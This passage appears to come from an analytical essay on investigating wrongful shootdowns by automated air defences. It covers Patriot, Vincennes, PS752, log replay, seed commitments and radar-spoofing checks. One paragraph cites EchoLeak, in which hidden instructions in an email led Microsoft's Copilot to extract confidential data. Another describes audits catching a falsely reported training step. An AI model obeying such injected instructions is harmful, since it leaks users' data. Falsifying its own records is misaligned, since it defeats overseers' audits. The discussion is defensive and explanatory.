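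An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough information to abort the missile after launch and had not done so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and argued that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubted that the launch crew even knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18.

The standby rule also shows that an emergency restriction can create a new risk. It added a human decision before firing, but an order to get ready then had the effect of an order to fire. Commanders might reasonably restrict the battery before investigators had finished, but they would need to test it under the restriction too.

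After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

### Two engagements out of eleven

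The Army Research Laboratory's often-quoted figure is that 18% of Patriot engagements in the invasion were fratricides, meaning attacks on friendly forces. The figure is based on eleven engagements by American units, nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and the two against friendly aircraft. One fewer fratricide among the eleven would have made the rate 9%, and one more would have made it 27%.

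If the eleven engagements are treated as independent trials with the same underlying risk, the 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result) is roughly 2% to 52%. This interval understates the uncertainty, because commanders changed the operating rules between the two shootdowns and the risk probably wasn't the same throughout.

There is also some disagreement about what to count. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25%. The third came two days after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. It was a dangerous failure of identification, but the Patriot did not fire.

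Neither percentage measures the risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a Patriot battery, because neither counts the friendly flights that came within range and passed safely, as nearly all did. If Iraq had fired ninety more ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged every one, the fratricide rate would have dropped to about 2% without making any pilot safer. The 18% also can't be compared with the hypothetical battery's approved rate of one in 1,000, which counts every encounter, whether or not the battery fired.

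Investigators could nevertheless tell from two wrongful shootdowns that something was wrong, because they could examine how each had happened. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed poorly and had shown the same deficiency in training exercises. According to Ding, the board's task force remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

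The full report is secret, but Hawley quotes two of its recommendations. The board wanted Patriot to move away from full automation towards more operator control over engagements. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises in them.

These recommended changes were hard to make. Hawley's team watched the preparations for a 2006 test of new Patriot software, which the Army had written partly to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Crews completed their training events without reaching the expected level of performance. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common.

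### Dhahran, Vincennes and Gettysburg

Patriot had failed in a different way near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, when it did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. As Ding recounts, Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made the system track incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

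Every system with that software had the error, so it was a design defect. But a newly started system would have tracked normally, and engineers who tested one briefly after the attack could have concluded that it worked. Investigators should therefore record how long the battery had been running, and any later test should reproduce both that running time and the radar data.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would. The official investigation and later congressional hearings mainly blamed human error under stress. One explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit.

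The naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed the Vincennes case and offered a more mechanical explanation. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked for an update on the old number, it would have received accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding treats this as a possibility, and some other accounts suggest that the crew mistook falling distances for falling altitudes. In both explanations, the computer held correct information but the crew misinterpreted it.

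In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The Navy published its command investigation a year later. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the investigation looked beyond the final decision to fire and found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

The Dhahran inquiry blamed the software, the Vincennes inquiry blamed the crew, and the Gettysburg investigation blamed both training and equipment. Each finding could be right, but the Vincennes case shows how an inquiry can blame a crew for an error and pay too little attention to why they made it.

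### The F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent large friendly-fire loss still has no public explanation. Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, and all six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

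This appears to be the latest official finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relied on the March statement. News searches up to early December found no published cause.

It is not settled what kind of weapon shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to activity in the area. Officials have not confirmed this. If it is true, we can learn little from the case about ground batteries, so it is not yet sound evidence about automated air defence.

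### When software meets its requirements

Ding thinks inquiries often clear software too easily because they define failure narrowly, as code not meeting its requirements. Under that definition, code that did exactly what the contract asked for cannot have failed, however badly it suited its users. Ding's example is the Navy's report on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017. The report blamed the crew and noted that the software had performed flawlessly. Later investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

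Ding traces such problems to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials and contractors write the requirements, then design, build, test and deploy the system in that order. Its operators have little say until near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. They may end up with a confusing display, or a system that fails in conditions its designers never expected, as at Dhahran. Sometimes the Army fields a system even though testers have found a fault.

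Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built the Aegis system on the Vincennes, had asked for a display that showed directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include it, so operators had to work out the change during combat by comparing altitudes from different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

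Boards may overlook this history partly because of who sits on them. Ding argues that they usually consist of military operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. He counted more than 70 references to the Vincennes's captain in the official 153-page report, and none to RCA. This shows where the investigators looked, though it can't show that they would have found the cause at RCA. (Whether victims can sue such a contractor is a separate matter, discussed later.)

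The battery's randomiser could likewise meet its requirements exactly. But if nobody asked the operators whether five seconds was long enough to recognise a transport, the error was made when the requirements were written.

### Training, fatigue and complexity

Three other explanations compete with Ding's. The first is that better training and a more careful organisation would have prevented the accidents. The second is that exhausted people make mistakes. The third, which sociologists call *normal accidents* theory, is that failures are bound to occur in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every way the parts might interact.

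Training clearly mattered in the Patriot cases. Hawley found that the Army placed inexperienced people in key positions and taught them routines but gave them little practice in judging unusual situations. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Whether he is right about the Tornado depends partly on the disputed decision time. A better crew could probably have done little in ten seconds, but with a minute it might have held its fire long enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft, as the RAF board suggested.

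But training cannot excuse the designers, because the Army had reason to know about the weakness. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify targets. Developers did not fully fix this in later software, and the information did not reach the training courses. The crews therefore trusted a system that others knew could be wrong. This supports Ding, although the organisation that wrote the courses also failed.

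The evidence for fatigue comes from the McCain's collision at sea, where the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sailors on the bridge were "acutely fatigued". The RAF board did not list fatigue among its factors for the Tornado. That shootdown happened at nearly three in the morning, so tiredness would have been worth checking, but the hour alone does not establish fatigue. Boredom may have been as serious a problem. Hawley recalls an Army general asking how crews could stay vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

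Complexity best explains the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several radars, a false track, an automatic mode and a misunderstood order combined in a way that would have been hard to predict. Ding accepts that normal accidents theory fits this case better than the others. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well, since testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

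A better organisation could probably have prevented the Dhahran failure, although Ding argues that it could not and blames the gap between the Army's users and its software contractors. By his own account, specialists knew that the error grew while the computer ran. A clear order to restart the computer regularly would presumably have kept the error small, and giving such an order is a matter of good organisation.

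His choice of cases is a further weakness. He picked accidents that other scholars had used to support the rival theories, which is a demanding test. But he says that American military software is typically built with the waterfall method. If so, most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method made no difference, and most systems that never had an accident would have been built the same way.

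Ding's one contrasting case is planning software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users throughout, and when the software struggled with the number of flights, they fixed it within twelve hours. This is encouraging, but he acknowledges that it was a single mission, and the software did not control a weapon.

His theory is more useful for explaining why a known hazard remained in a system for years than why an accident happened on a particular night. Investigators of the battery should ask who set the length of the short wait and what operators told them about it. They should also find out how much practice the crew had, how long it had been on duty, and what else was happening in the network.

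### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these systems was designed to choose its behaviour at random. If engineers had recreated the Tornado's descent with its IFF not responding, a Patriot using the same criteria should have classified it the same way nearly every time, with small variations in the radar data accounting for any exceptions, so they could have found the danger by repeating the flight.

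The engineers should make the battery take each approved wait in turn and see what happens. Simply repeating the transport's approach would be much less reliable, because the battery would draw the long wait 70% of the time. In five repetitions, there is a 17% chance (0.7^5) that it would never draw the short one, and the engineers might see five safe outcomes and wrongly conclude that the approach was safe.

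In another respect, randomisation makes the investigators' work easier. The RAF board had to judge what the crew would have seen on its display if it had waited longer, and could say only that the Tornado would "probably" have received a new label. With the battery, investigators can find the alternative, a long wait, in the specification and can see from the log that it would have saved the transport.

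Operators of the hypothetical battery would be worse off than a Patriot crew. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case gave a dangerous order because he had lost track of which mode his batteries were in. The hypothetical battery's wait changes from one encounter to the next, so a crew that cannot see which wait has been drawn could easily make a similar mistake. Because most waits are long, operators may also get used to having fifteen seconds. If the designers hid the draw from the crew, or the trainers practised mostly with long waits, an inquiry should count that choice as a contributory factor even if the randomiser worked perfectly.

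The Patriot boards also never had to consider a risk that someone had calculated and accepted in advance. They could criticise broad criteria or poor training without anyone replying that occasional wrongful shootdowns were expected and that this one was within the agreed rate. These cases therefore do not show how a board would respond to that defence.

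## Replaying the recorded decision

To replay a decision, investigators rerun the weapon's software on the recorded inputs and random numbers and check whether it makes the same choice. For the battery, they want to know why it gave the transport five seconds rather than fifteen to answer the IFF query. A replay can show whether the random draw was genuine, and often whether the software and settings were the ones the authority had cleared.

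### Working through the replay

Before anyone restarts the battery, technicians copy everything the software could have used that evening, including the settings, the state of the randomiser and the computer's clock, because even a small omission can change the result of the replay. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to language models on different types of processor. One model's standard template inserted the current date into every question. When the tests ran over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of the questions gave diverging results for that reason alone. Anyone who had missed the date would have blamed the processors.

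Next, investigators check whether the battery was running the certified software. They compute a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the certified copy. They must check the settings as well as the program, because the 30% may be stored in a separate file that a technician can edit. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), an article on checking automated decisions, notes that US election officials have often used updated voting software that nobody had certified, because they wanted new functions or bug fixes in time. An army at war would feel the same pressure, so a mismatch would not be surprising.

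Investigators then recompute the random number. Most computers make random-looking numbers with a *pseudorandom generator*, which starts from a number called the *seed* and applies the same arithmetic rule over and over. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 21, add 51 and keep the final two digits. From a seed of 28 it gives 39, then 70, then 21, which the battery would read as 0.39, 0.70 and 0.21. Anyone with the seed and the rule will get the same sequence. A real weapon needs a far more complicated rule, so that an enemy who has watched a few waits can't work out the next one, but investigators can check its numbers in the same way.

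The investigators also need to know how many random numbers the battery had already drawn. If the shootdown used its third draw, the number should be 0.21. Someone who miscounted by one would get 0.70 or 0.92 and suspect a fault that wasn't there.

Some randomisers take their numbers from physical noise or from the computer's operating system, so investigators have no seed to work from. Kroll and colleagues found that the US State Department's lottery for immigrant visas appeared to work this way, so nobody could rerun it and get the same winners. If a weapon's randomiser works this way, investigators have to rely on the number in the log and can't check it by rerunning the randomiser.

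Investigators next check the probabilities. The battery's probabilities are fixed at 30% and 70%, so they only have to read the settings. A more complex weapon might calculate the probabilities from its inputs, for example giving the short wait a higher probability when an aircraft is fast. Investigators would then enter the recorded speed and check whether the software produces the same probability.

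Finally, investigators compare the result with what the weapon did. The battery takes the short wait of five seconds if its random number is below 0.30. The recorded number is 0.21, and the battery fired five seconds after the query, as it should have. Investigators should get the firing time from a source other than the battery's log if they can, such as another radar that tracked the interceptor, because a log entry reading "short wait" shows only what the software chose. If everything agrees and nothing else in the unit was faulty, the draw was sanctioned, although the inputs and the specification still need checking.

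### A fault that made no difference

Now suppose the settings file contained 0.45 instead of 0.30. This is a malfunction, but whether it killed the transport's crew depends on the number the battery drew.

| Random number | Wait at the approved 0.30 | Wait at the loaded 0.45 | Did the error decide the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Short | Short | No |
| 0.38 | Long | Short | Yes |
| 0.62 | Long | Long | No |

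At 0.21, a correctly set battery would also have fired early. At 0.38, it would have waited up to fifteen seconds, received the answer after eight seconds and held its fire. In that case, the wrong setting would have caused the loss.

Finding a fault is therefore a separate task from finding that it caused the harm. Even with a draw of 0.21, commanders must correct every battery loaded with 0.45, because each will take about 150 extra short waits in every 1,000 encounters. But a board that stopped after finding the wrong number in the file would give the families a false explanation.

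The random number is easy to record and valuable here. Without it, investigators would know only that the battery had drawn a number below 0.45. A third of that range lies between 0.30 and 0.45, so they would have to report a one-in-three chance that the error decided the event.

The wrong threshold also makes ICAO's definition of a contributory factor harder to apply. Before the draw, the error raised the chance of a short wait from 30% to 45%, so the accident would have been less likely without it. Once investigators know the number drawn was 0.21, they can see that the outcome would have been the same without the error. Both statements are true, and a board should say which one it means.

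The seed can also help when the randomiser has jammed. If the jam left the seed and the count intact, investigators can compute the number the battery should have drawn. The jam changed the decision if that number is 0.64, but not if it is 0.21.

### Changing one thing and running it again

Once a replay reproduces the original choice, investigators can run *counterfactuals*, in which they change something and see whether the outcome changes.

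Investigators might rerun the decision thousands of times with the recorded inputs and a new random number each time. The share of runs with a short wait estimates the probability that the battery would have fired on this transport before its answer arrived. In 10,000 runs, a correct battery should choose the short wait about 3,000 times, give or take 90. A result near 4,500 would point to the wrong threshold.

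The 10,000 runs are more useful when a weapon makes several random choices in a row. Ten successive choices between two options can combine in 1,024 ways, and it would be hard to work out by hand how many end badly. A single choice between two waits doesn't need the runs, because the specification already gives the answer.

The 30% is a *conditional harm rate*, the probability of harm in one kind of situation. It is compatible with the approved average of one in 1,000 if friendly aircraft rarely dive towards the base and answer late. Whether anyone should have accepted 30% for those that do is a question about the specification.

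Investigators can also keep the random number at 0.21 and change the inputs. If the transport answers after four seconds, the battery holds its fire. If the transport descends gently, the battery never sends a query. These runs show that, given a short wait, the loss required both the late answer and the steep descent.

Software may use more or fewer random numbers when its inputs change. If investigators restart from the same seed, the 0.21 may go to some other decision and the wait may get a different number, so they have to attach the 0.21 to the decision about the wait.

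A recording also becomes less reliable once the altered run departs from what happened. The claim that a long wait would have saved the crew assumes that the transport would still have answered after eight seconds if nobody had fired at it. That is a safe assumption if the transponder answered automatically. But the missile was already in the air when the answer came, and if the crew had seen the launch and reset the transponder, the shot might have caused the answer. The cockpit recorder could show whether the crew reset it.

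Investigators should also repeat the unaltered run several times before changing any inputs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving simulation that engineers ran 30 times with identical settings. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the program that calculated the car's movements did not always reach the same solution. If a simulator varies this much when nothing is changed, investigators cannot attribute a small difference in the result to an altered input.

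### Showing that nobody chose the seed afterwards

A replay is only as trustworthy as its seed. A manufacturer that wanted to hide a jammed randomiser could try seeds until one gave a number below 0.30 for the fatal encounter, which would take about three attempts on average. If the seed also had to reproduce the ten previous choices, say three short waits and seven long ones, it would take about 1,500 attempts, which a computer could still do easily. Kroll and colleagues note more generally that any outcome a random process could have produced looks valid, so a dishonest operator can keep drawing until it gets the one it wants.

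Their remedy is a *cryptographic commitment*. Before the battery enters service, the manufacturer puts the seed and a secret opening key through a mathematical function and gives the short result to an outside body, such as the safety board. In practice, nobody can work out the seed from the result, so an enemy who steals the result learns nothing about future waits. The manufacturer also cannot feasibly find a different seed and key that give the same result. After a shootdown, the manufacturer gives the original seed and key to the board, which repeats the calculation and checks that the results match.

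This proves that the seed existed beforehand, but the manufacturer could still have picked one it liked. *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addresses this problem with an example about airport searches. Each morning, officials commit to a secret number and then roll dice in public. The sum is the day's key, which determines which 5% of passengers they will search. Passengers can't predict the selection because they don't know the secret number, and officials can't control it because they committed before rolling the dice. At the end of the day, the officials reveal the secret number so that anyone can check the selection. Because the check comes afterwards, it can't stop a cheating official from searching the wrong person.

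For the battery, the manufacturer could supply the secret number, and the airbase could add its own once the board had the commitment. Somebody would still have to verify that the battery used the combined seed. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the numbers and using what he learned to buy winning tickets.

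The manufacturer could also deposit several commitments and later open only the most convenient one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates the advantage for someone who must reveal a random tenth of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The chance of getting a sample with no bad items rises from 35% with one commitment to 88% with five hidden attempts. If the manufacturer deposited five seeds for one battery, there would be an 83% chance that at least one gave a short wait for the fatal encounter. The board should therefore accept only one commitment for each battery and period. In the paper, independent servers enforce a similar rule by refusing a second commitment under the same name.

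A manufacturer may also fail to open its commitment, either because it never committed to a real seed or because it has destroyed the key. The board would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst. That seems fair if the manufacturer alone controlled the key, but less so if the key was in a command post that the enemy bombed.

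### Sealed records and selective replay

The same technique can protect the rest of the log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. If the battery sends the latest hash to an outside body every few minutes, its operators can't rewrite the evening's entries without detection after learning what they shot down.

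But a false entry can have a valid hash. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write in *ReplayAudit*, "a valid hash alone does not certify execution". Their system is for companies that pay a contractor to train a language model and can't watch the work. The contractor seals a record of every training step and periodically saves the complete state of the computation, including its random-number generator. An auditor waits until this is done, then chooses some steps at random and recomputes them from the last saved state.

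One test included a deliberately false report in a run of 100 steps. The sealed record gave the size of one update to the model as zero. The auditor recomputed it as about 0.085, and the run failed the audit. The record was already false when it was sealed and had not been altered since. Investigators should likewise recompute the draw recorded in the battery's log, even when every hash checks out.

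Selective replay is less useful for rare problems. An auditor who checks 10 random steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of picking the bad step if there is only one, and about a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten. A board should always replay the fatal encounter in full. It could then replay a random sample of earlier encounters to see whether the operators generally kept honest records, though a clean sample would be only weak evidence that they did.

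### When the same computation gives a different answer

A failed replay does not prove that the weapon malfunctioned. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an attempt to replay 111 recorded runs of AI programs working on software problems, of which only 80 replayed exactly. In the rest, the commands had printed values that change from run to run. The researchers dropped those runs rather than patch them, because continuing from an altered state would have meant studying a different history. Accident investigators can't drop the one encounter they have to explain, but they can report the mismatch and look for the first point where it appears.

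The hardware can cause mismatches too. Cooper and colleagues ran identical calculations on three types of Nvidia processor, using an existing method meant to make results more repeatable. None of their seven test cases gave identical results on all three. Where the results from two processors differed, 88% to 99% of the output values were different, though by less than five millionths of the output's scale. The processors had added the same numbers in different orders and rounded differently. Differences this small change a decision only when two options are almost tied.

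Investigators should therefore use the same type of processor as the battery. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate cards of the same model gave identical results, although the number of tasks a card handled at once could change them. The designer can also remove much of the variation in advance. When Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions, their results matched exactly on all three processors. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps exactly on matching equipment, but making the computation repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to the running time of a mid-sized model. That could be a serious delay for a weapon with seconds to decide.

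All these measurements come from language models, and rounding is unlikely to change the result when a battery compares 0.21 with a fixed 0.30. The risk is greater if a neural network calculates the probability. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions repeatedly through four models and found that probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A probability of 0.30 is well inside the unstable range.

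Investigators can handle this by reporting how close the draw was to the threshold. Suppose repeated runs put the threshold between 0.295 and 0.305. A draw of 0.21 gives a short wait wherever in that range the threshold lies. Investigators would be unable to say which wait the battery should have chosen only if the draw fell inside the range, which should happen about once in a hundred encounters.

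### What the weapon should record

Most of this is impossible unless the weapon's designers planned for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what developers should keep so that others can investigate AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as web browsers. The recommended records include every component's inputs and outputs, along with timestamps, exact versions, settings and random seeds. The list below adds a few items for the battery.

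| Record | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw radar and IFF data, with arrival times | Rerun the software on the same data in the same order |
| Output of each component, from radar to launcher | Find where the first error appeared |
| Software version, settings and change history | Compare the unit with the certified version and see who changed a threshold |
| Seed, each random number and a running count | Recompute the draw |
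| Loaded probabilities and the resulting choice | Check that the number led to the right wait |
| Processor type and time since the last restart | Reproduce faults that depend on the machine or on how long it has run |
| What the operators saw and pressed | Judge whether they could have stopped the shot |

The list includes arrival times because late or reordered messages can change the result. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) reports this effect in automated vehicles.

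Ezell and colleagues illustrate how missing logs limit an investigation with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. From the public information, they could say only that the assistant might have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or might have recognised them and complied anyway, which would be a different fault needing a different repair.

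They recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. The longer period applies to weapons. Operators should keep logs of routine encounters as well as accidents, because investigators will need a long series of draws to test whether short waits came up 30% of the time.

A battery usually survives its shots, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log. If the drone's owner had committed to a seed and kept a copy at base, investigators could still recompute the random number, provided they knew how many draws the drone had made. They could not recover the sensor inputs unless the drone had transmitted them before impact, and a drone may have to stay silent to avoid detection.

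Even a complete log may contain false inputs. If an enemy transmitter made the transport look like a diving attacker, the battery recorded those false returns accurately, and every replay will end with the same short wait and the same shot. Investigators need evidence from outside the battery to find out whether the transport was diving.

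## Checking for spoofing and other false inputs

A battery that received false radar returns can pass a replay perfectly, because the replay uses the same returns. Its response was correct for a diving aircraft that had not answered in time, but the replay cannot show that the real transport was descending gently.

Other automated systems have the same weakness. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) lists four ways to make an AI system do harm: training it to do harm, giving it a harmful objective, altering its internals, or feeding it misleading inputs without altering it. Its example of misleading inputs is a sticker that a delivery drone mistakes for its drop point. An examiner who took the drone apart afterwards would find no fault in it.

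### Evidence from outside the battery

The transport's flight recorder is probably the best evidence of how it descended, because it stores height and speed measured on board, which a false radar return can't change. If the recorder shows a gentle descent and the battery's log shows a dive, the battery's data on the descent was false.

If the crash destroyed the recorder, investigators can use records from other sensors, such as those of a neighbouring battery, a patrol aircraft or the airbase's traffic radar. A sensor of a different kind in a different place is the most useful, because the same false signal is less likely to have affected both. But air defence units often share tracks over a network, so a neighbour's log may contain a copy of the battery's own false track. Investigators should trace each track to the antenna that produced it.

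Investigators also need the raw signal. A log may keep only finished tracks, with a position and speed for each aircraft, and a false track can look ordinary in that form. The raw recording lets engineers check whether the signal behaved like an echo from a solid object. Radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, and many radars also measure speed separately, from the change in the echo's frequency. The change in distance should match the measured speed, so if an aircraft gets 200 metres closer every second, the frequency change should also correspond to 200 metres per second.

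Engineers can also check signal strength. When an aircraft halves its distance from a radar, its echo should become about sixteen times stronger. Real echoes also flicker as an aircraft turns, so one odd reading is weak evidence of a false input, but a mismatch that lasts for the whole track is harder to attribute to flicker. Engineers can also compare the battery's time and position logs with those of nearby receivers. If the battery and the other receivers logged a jump in time or position at the same moment, something outside the battery probably caused it.

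Wreckage can show an aircraft's heading and angle when it hit the ground, and sometimes the state of its transponder. In other cases, investigators use it mainly to determine who fired. After missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, a munitions researcher told Stewart and Ali (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*) that investigators trying to determine responsibility would generally examine munition remnants. Such remnants can identify a missile but can't show why someone aimed it there.

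Investigators will also want to know whether the enemy had suitable transmitters within range, whether other units reported interference that evening, and whether similar false tracks have appeared elsewhere. If the enemy boasts of the shootdown afterwards, that is very weak evidence of spoofing, since it would have reason to boast whether or not it had caused the shootdown.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

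To combine these clues, a board can start with *prior probabilities*, its estimates of how likely each explanation is before it sees the test results. It multiplies each prior by the probability of getting the result if that explanation is true, then scales the products so that they add up to one. The figures below are hypothetical and only illustrate the method.

| | Sanctioned draw | Malfunction | Deception |
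|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the replay succeeds | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Probability after a successful replay | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chance that an independent radar contradicts the track | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability after the contradiction | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

For the replay, the products are 0.495, 0.030 and 0.190, which add up to 0.715. Dividing each by 0.715 gives the third row. The malfunction column includes a 10% chance of success because some faults, such as a receiver that registers answers late, corrupt the inputs before the battery records them. A flawed specification has no separate column because a weapon that follows one would do as well in both tests as a weapon with a sound specification. The sanctioned-draw column therefore covers any proper draw on true inputs.

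The replay nearly rules out a malfunction but barely helps distinguish a sanctioned draw from deception. Its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other, is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The contradicting radar's ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16 in favour of deception. If the radar had agreed with the battery's track instead, the probability of deception would have dropped from 27% to about 7%. A manufacturer that publishes the replay but doesn't mention other radars has therefore left out the more informative test.

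The board could easily have started with different priors. The next table varies the prior for deception and keeps the same ratio between the priors for the other two explanations.

| Prior for deception | After the replay | After the replay and the contradicting radar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 7% | 54% |
| 20% | 27% | 85% |
| 40% | 49% | 94% |

If a board initially thought deception very unlikely, perhaps because the enemy had no known equipment in range, it should still doubt deception after considering the contradictory radar evidence. With a prior of 5%, that evidence would make deception just "more likely than not". The board should publish its prior and the reasons for it, so that readers with a different prior can redo the calculation. If the board raised its prior to 40% because of intelligence reports of enemy transmitters, it can't count the same reports again as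 evidence.

The 0.05 matters at least as much, and investigators can measure it by checking how often the two radars disagree in routine encounters when nobody suspects an enemy. If the radars disagree 20% of the time rather than 5%, the probability of deception after both tests falls from 85% to about 60%.

Multiplying the results this way also assumes that they are independent under each explanation. If there was deception, for example, learning that the replay succeeded should not change the probability that the other radar disagrees. This assumption seems reasonable here, but it often fails when investigators add more sensors. Suppose a second outside radar also contradicts the track. If it is independent of the first and has the same error rates, the probability of deception rises to about 99%. If it received its track from the first outside radar, the probability should stay at 85%.

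A worse problem is that the 85% is too high because the list of explanations leaves out honest error. The outside radar can show that the battery's picture was false, but not that an enemy falsified it. A crew that set up its radar facing the wrong way would produce the same contradiction. Suppose the board adds honest input error as a fourth explanation with a prior of 10%, cuts each of the other three priors by a tenth to make room, and treats both test results as equally likely under honest error and deception. From the same evidence, deception then ends at about 58% and honest error at 32%.

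### An enemy who waits for the short draw

An incident can involve both deception and chance. An adversary who can't influence the randomiser may still be able to create a situation in which the battery errs 30% of the time. If the adversary does this once, the battery will probably draw the long wait and nothing will happen. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one error is 83%, because the chance of drawing the long wait every time is only 17%.

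The enemy had arranged circumstances in which an error was likely sooner or later. Investigators who examined only the fatal encounter would find a genuine draw with an approved probability of 30%. They might well call it bad luck, which would be accurate for the draw itself but would leave out the enemy's role.

The approved average of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. If that situation is the only source of such errors, the average holds only if it arises in about one in 300 encounters. If an enemy makes it arise in one in 20, the expected rate rises to 15 per 1,000, even with every part of the battery working as specified.

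To find signs of spoofing, investigators should search the log for earlier encounters in which an aircraft seemed to dive, failed to answer quickly and survived because the battery drew the long wait. At the assumed natural frequency, the chance that the dangerous situation arises five or more times in 100 encounters, whichever waits the battery draws, is only about one in 40,000. Such a cluster would show that something had changed, but not necessarily because of an enemy. A new steep approach route, or a squadron whose transponders all answer slowly, could produce the same pattern. Investigators would need to compare each occasion with outside radar before blaming an enemy, which would be impossible if operators had deleted the records of uneventful encounters.

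### Flight PS752

The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 involved false inputs, but no enemy has been shown to have caused them. The airliner took off from Tehran at 6.12 am on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces. Iran expected retaliation and had put its air defences on high alert. A mobile missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people aboard.

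Iran's civil aviation authority said in July 2020 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, according to the defence publisher Janes (2020). They therefore thought the airliner was coming from roughly the southwest, when it was coming from the airport to their southeast. The unit tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the message apparently never reached the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight and might have noticed the error. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, put the misalignment at 105 degrees and said that the operator had fired without the required approval.

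Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, appointed a forensic team to review Iran's account. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the team accepted that the missile unit was probably misaligned, which would have made the airliner seem to approach from the direction of Iraq. But the team argued that this error alone should not have led to a shootdown, and that the unit's commanders should have caught it.

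The Canadian report's main argument was that a misaligned radar doesn't affect only one aircraft. Its section *Command and Control Failures* explains that the error would probably have skewed the direction of targets consistently. Nine other flights had left the same airport that morning, four of them after Iran said the unit had moved. Their flight paths were similar, so they too would have seemed to come from the southwest. If the operator had asked his superiors about them, as Iran said the procedure required, there would have been several chances to notice that departing airliners were appearing in the wrong place.

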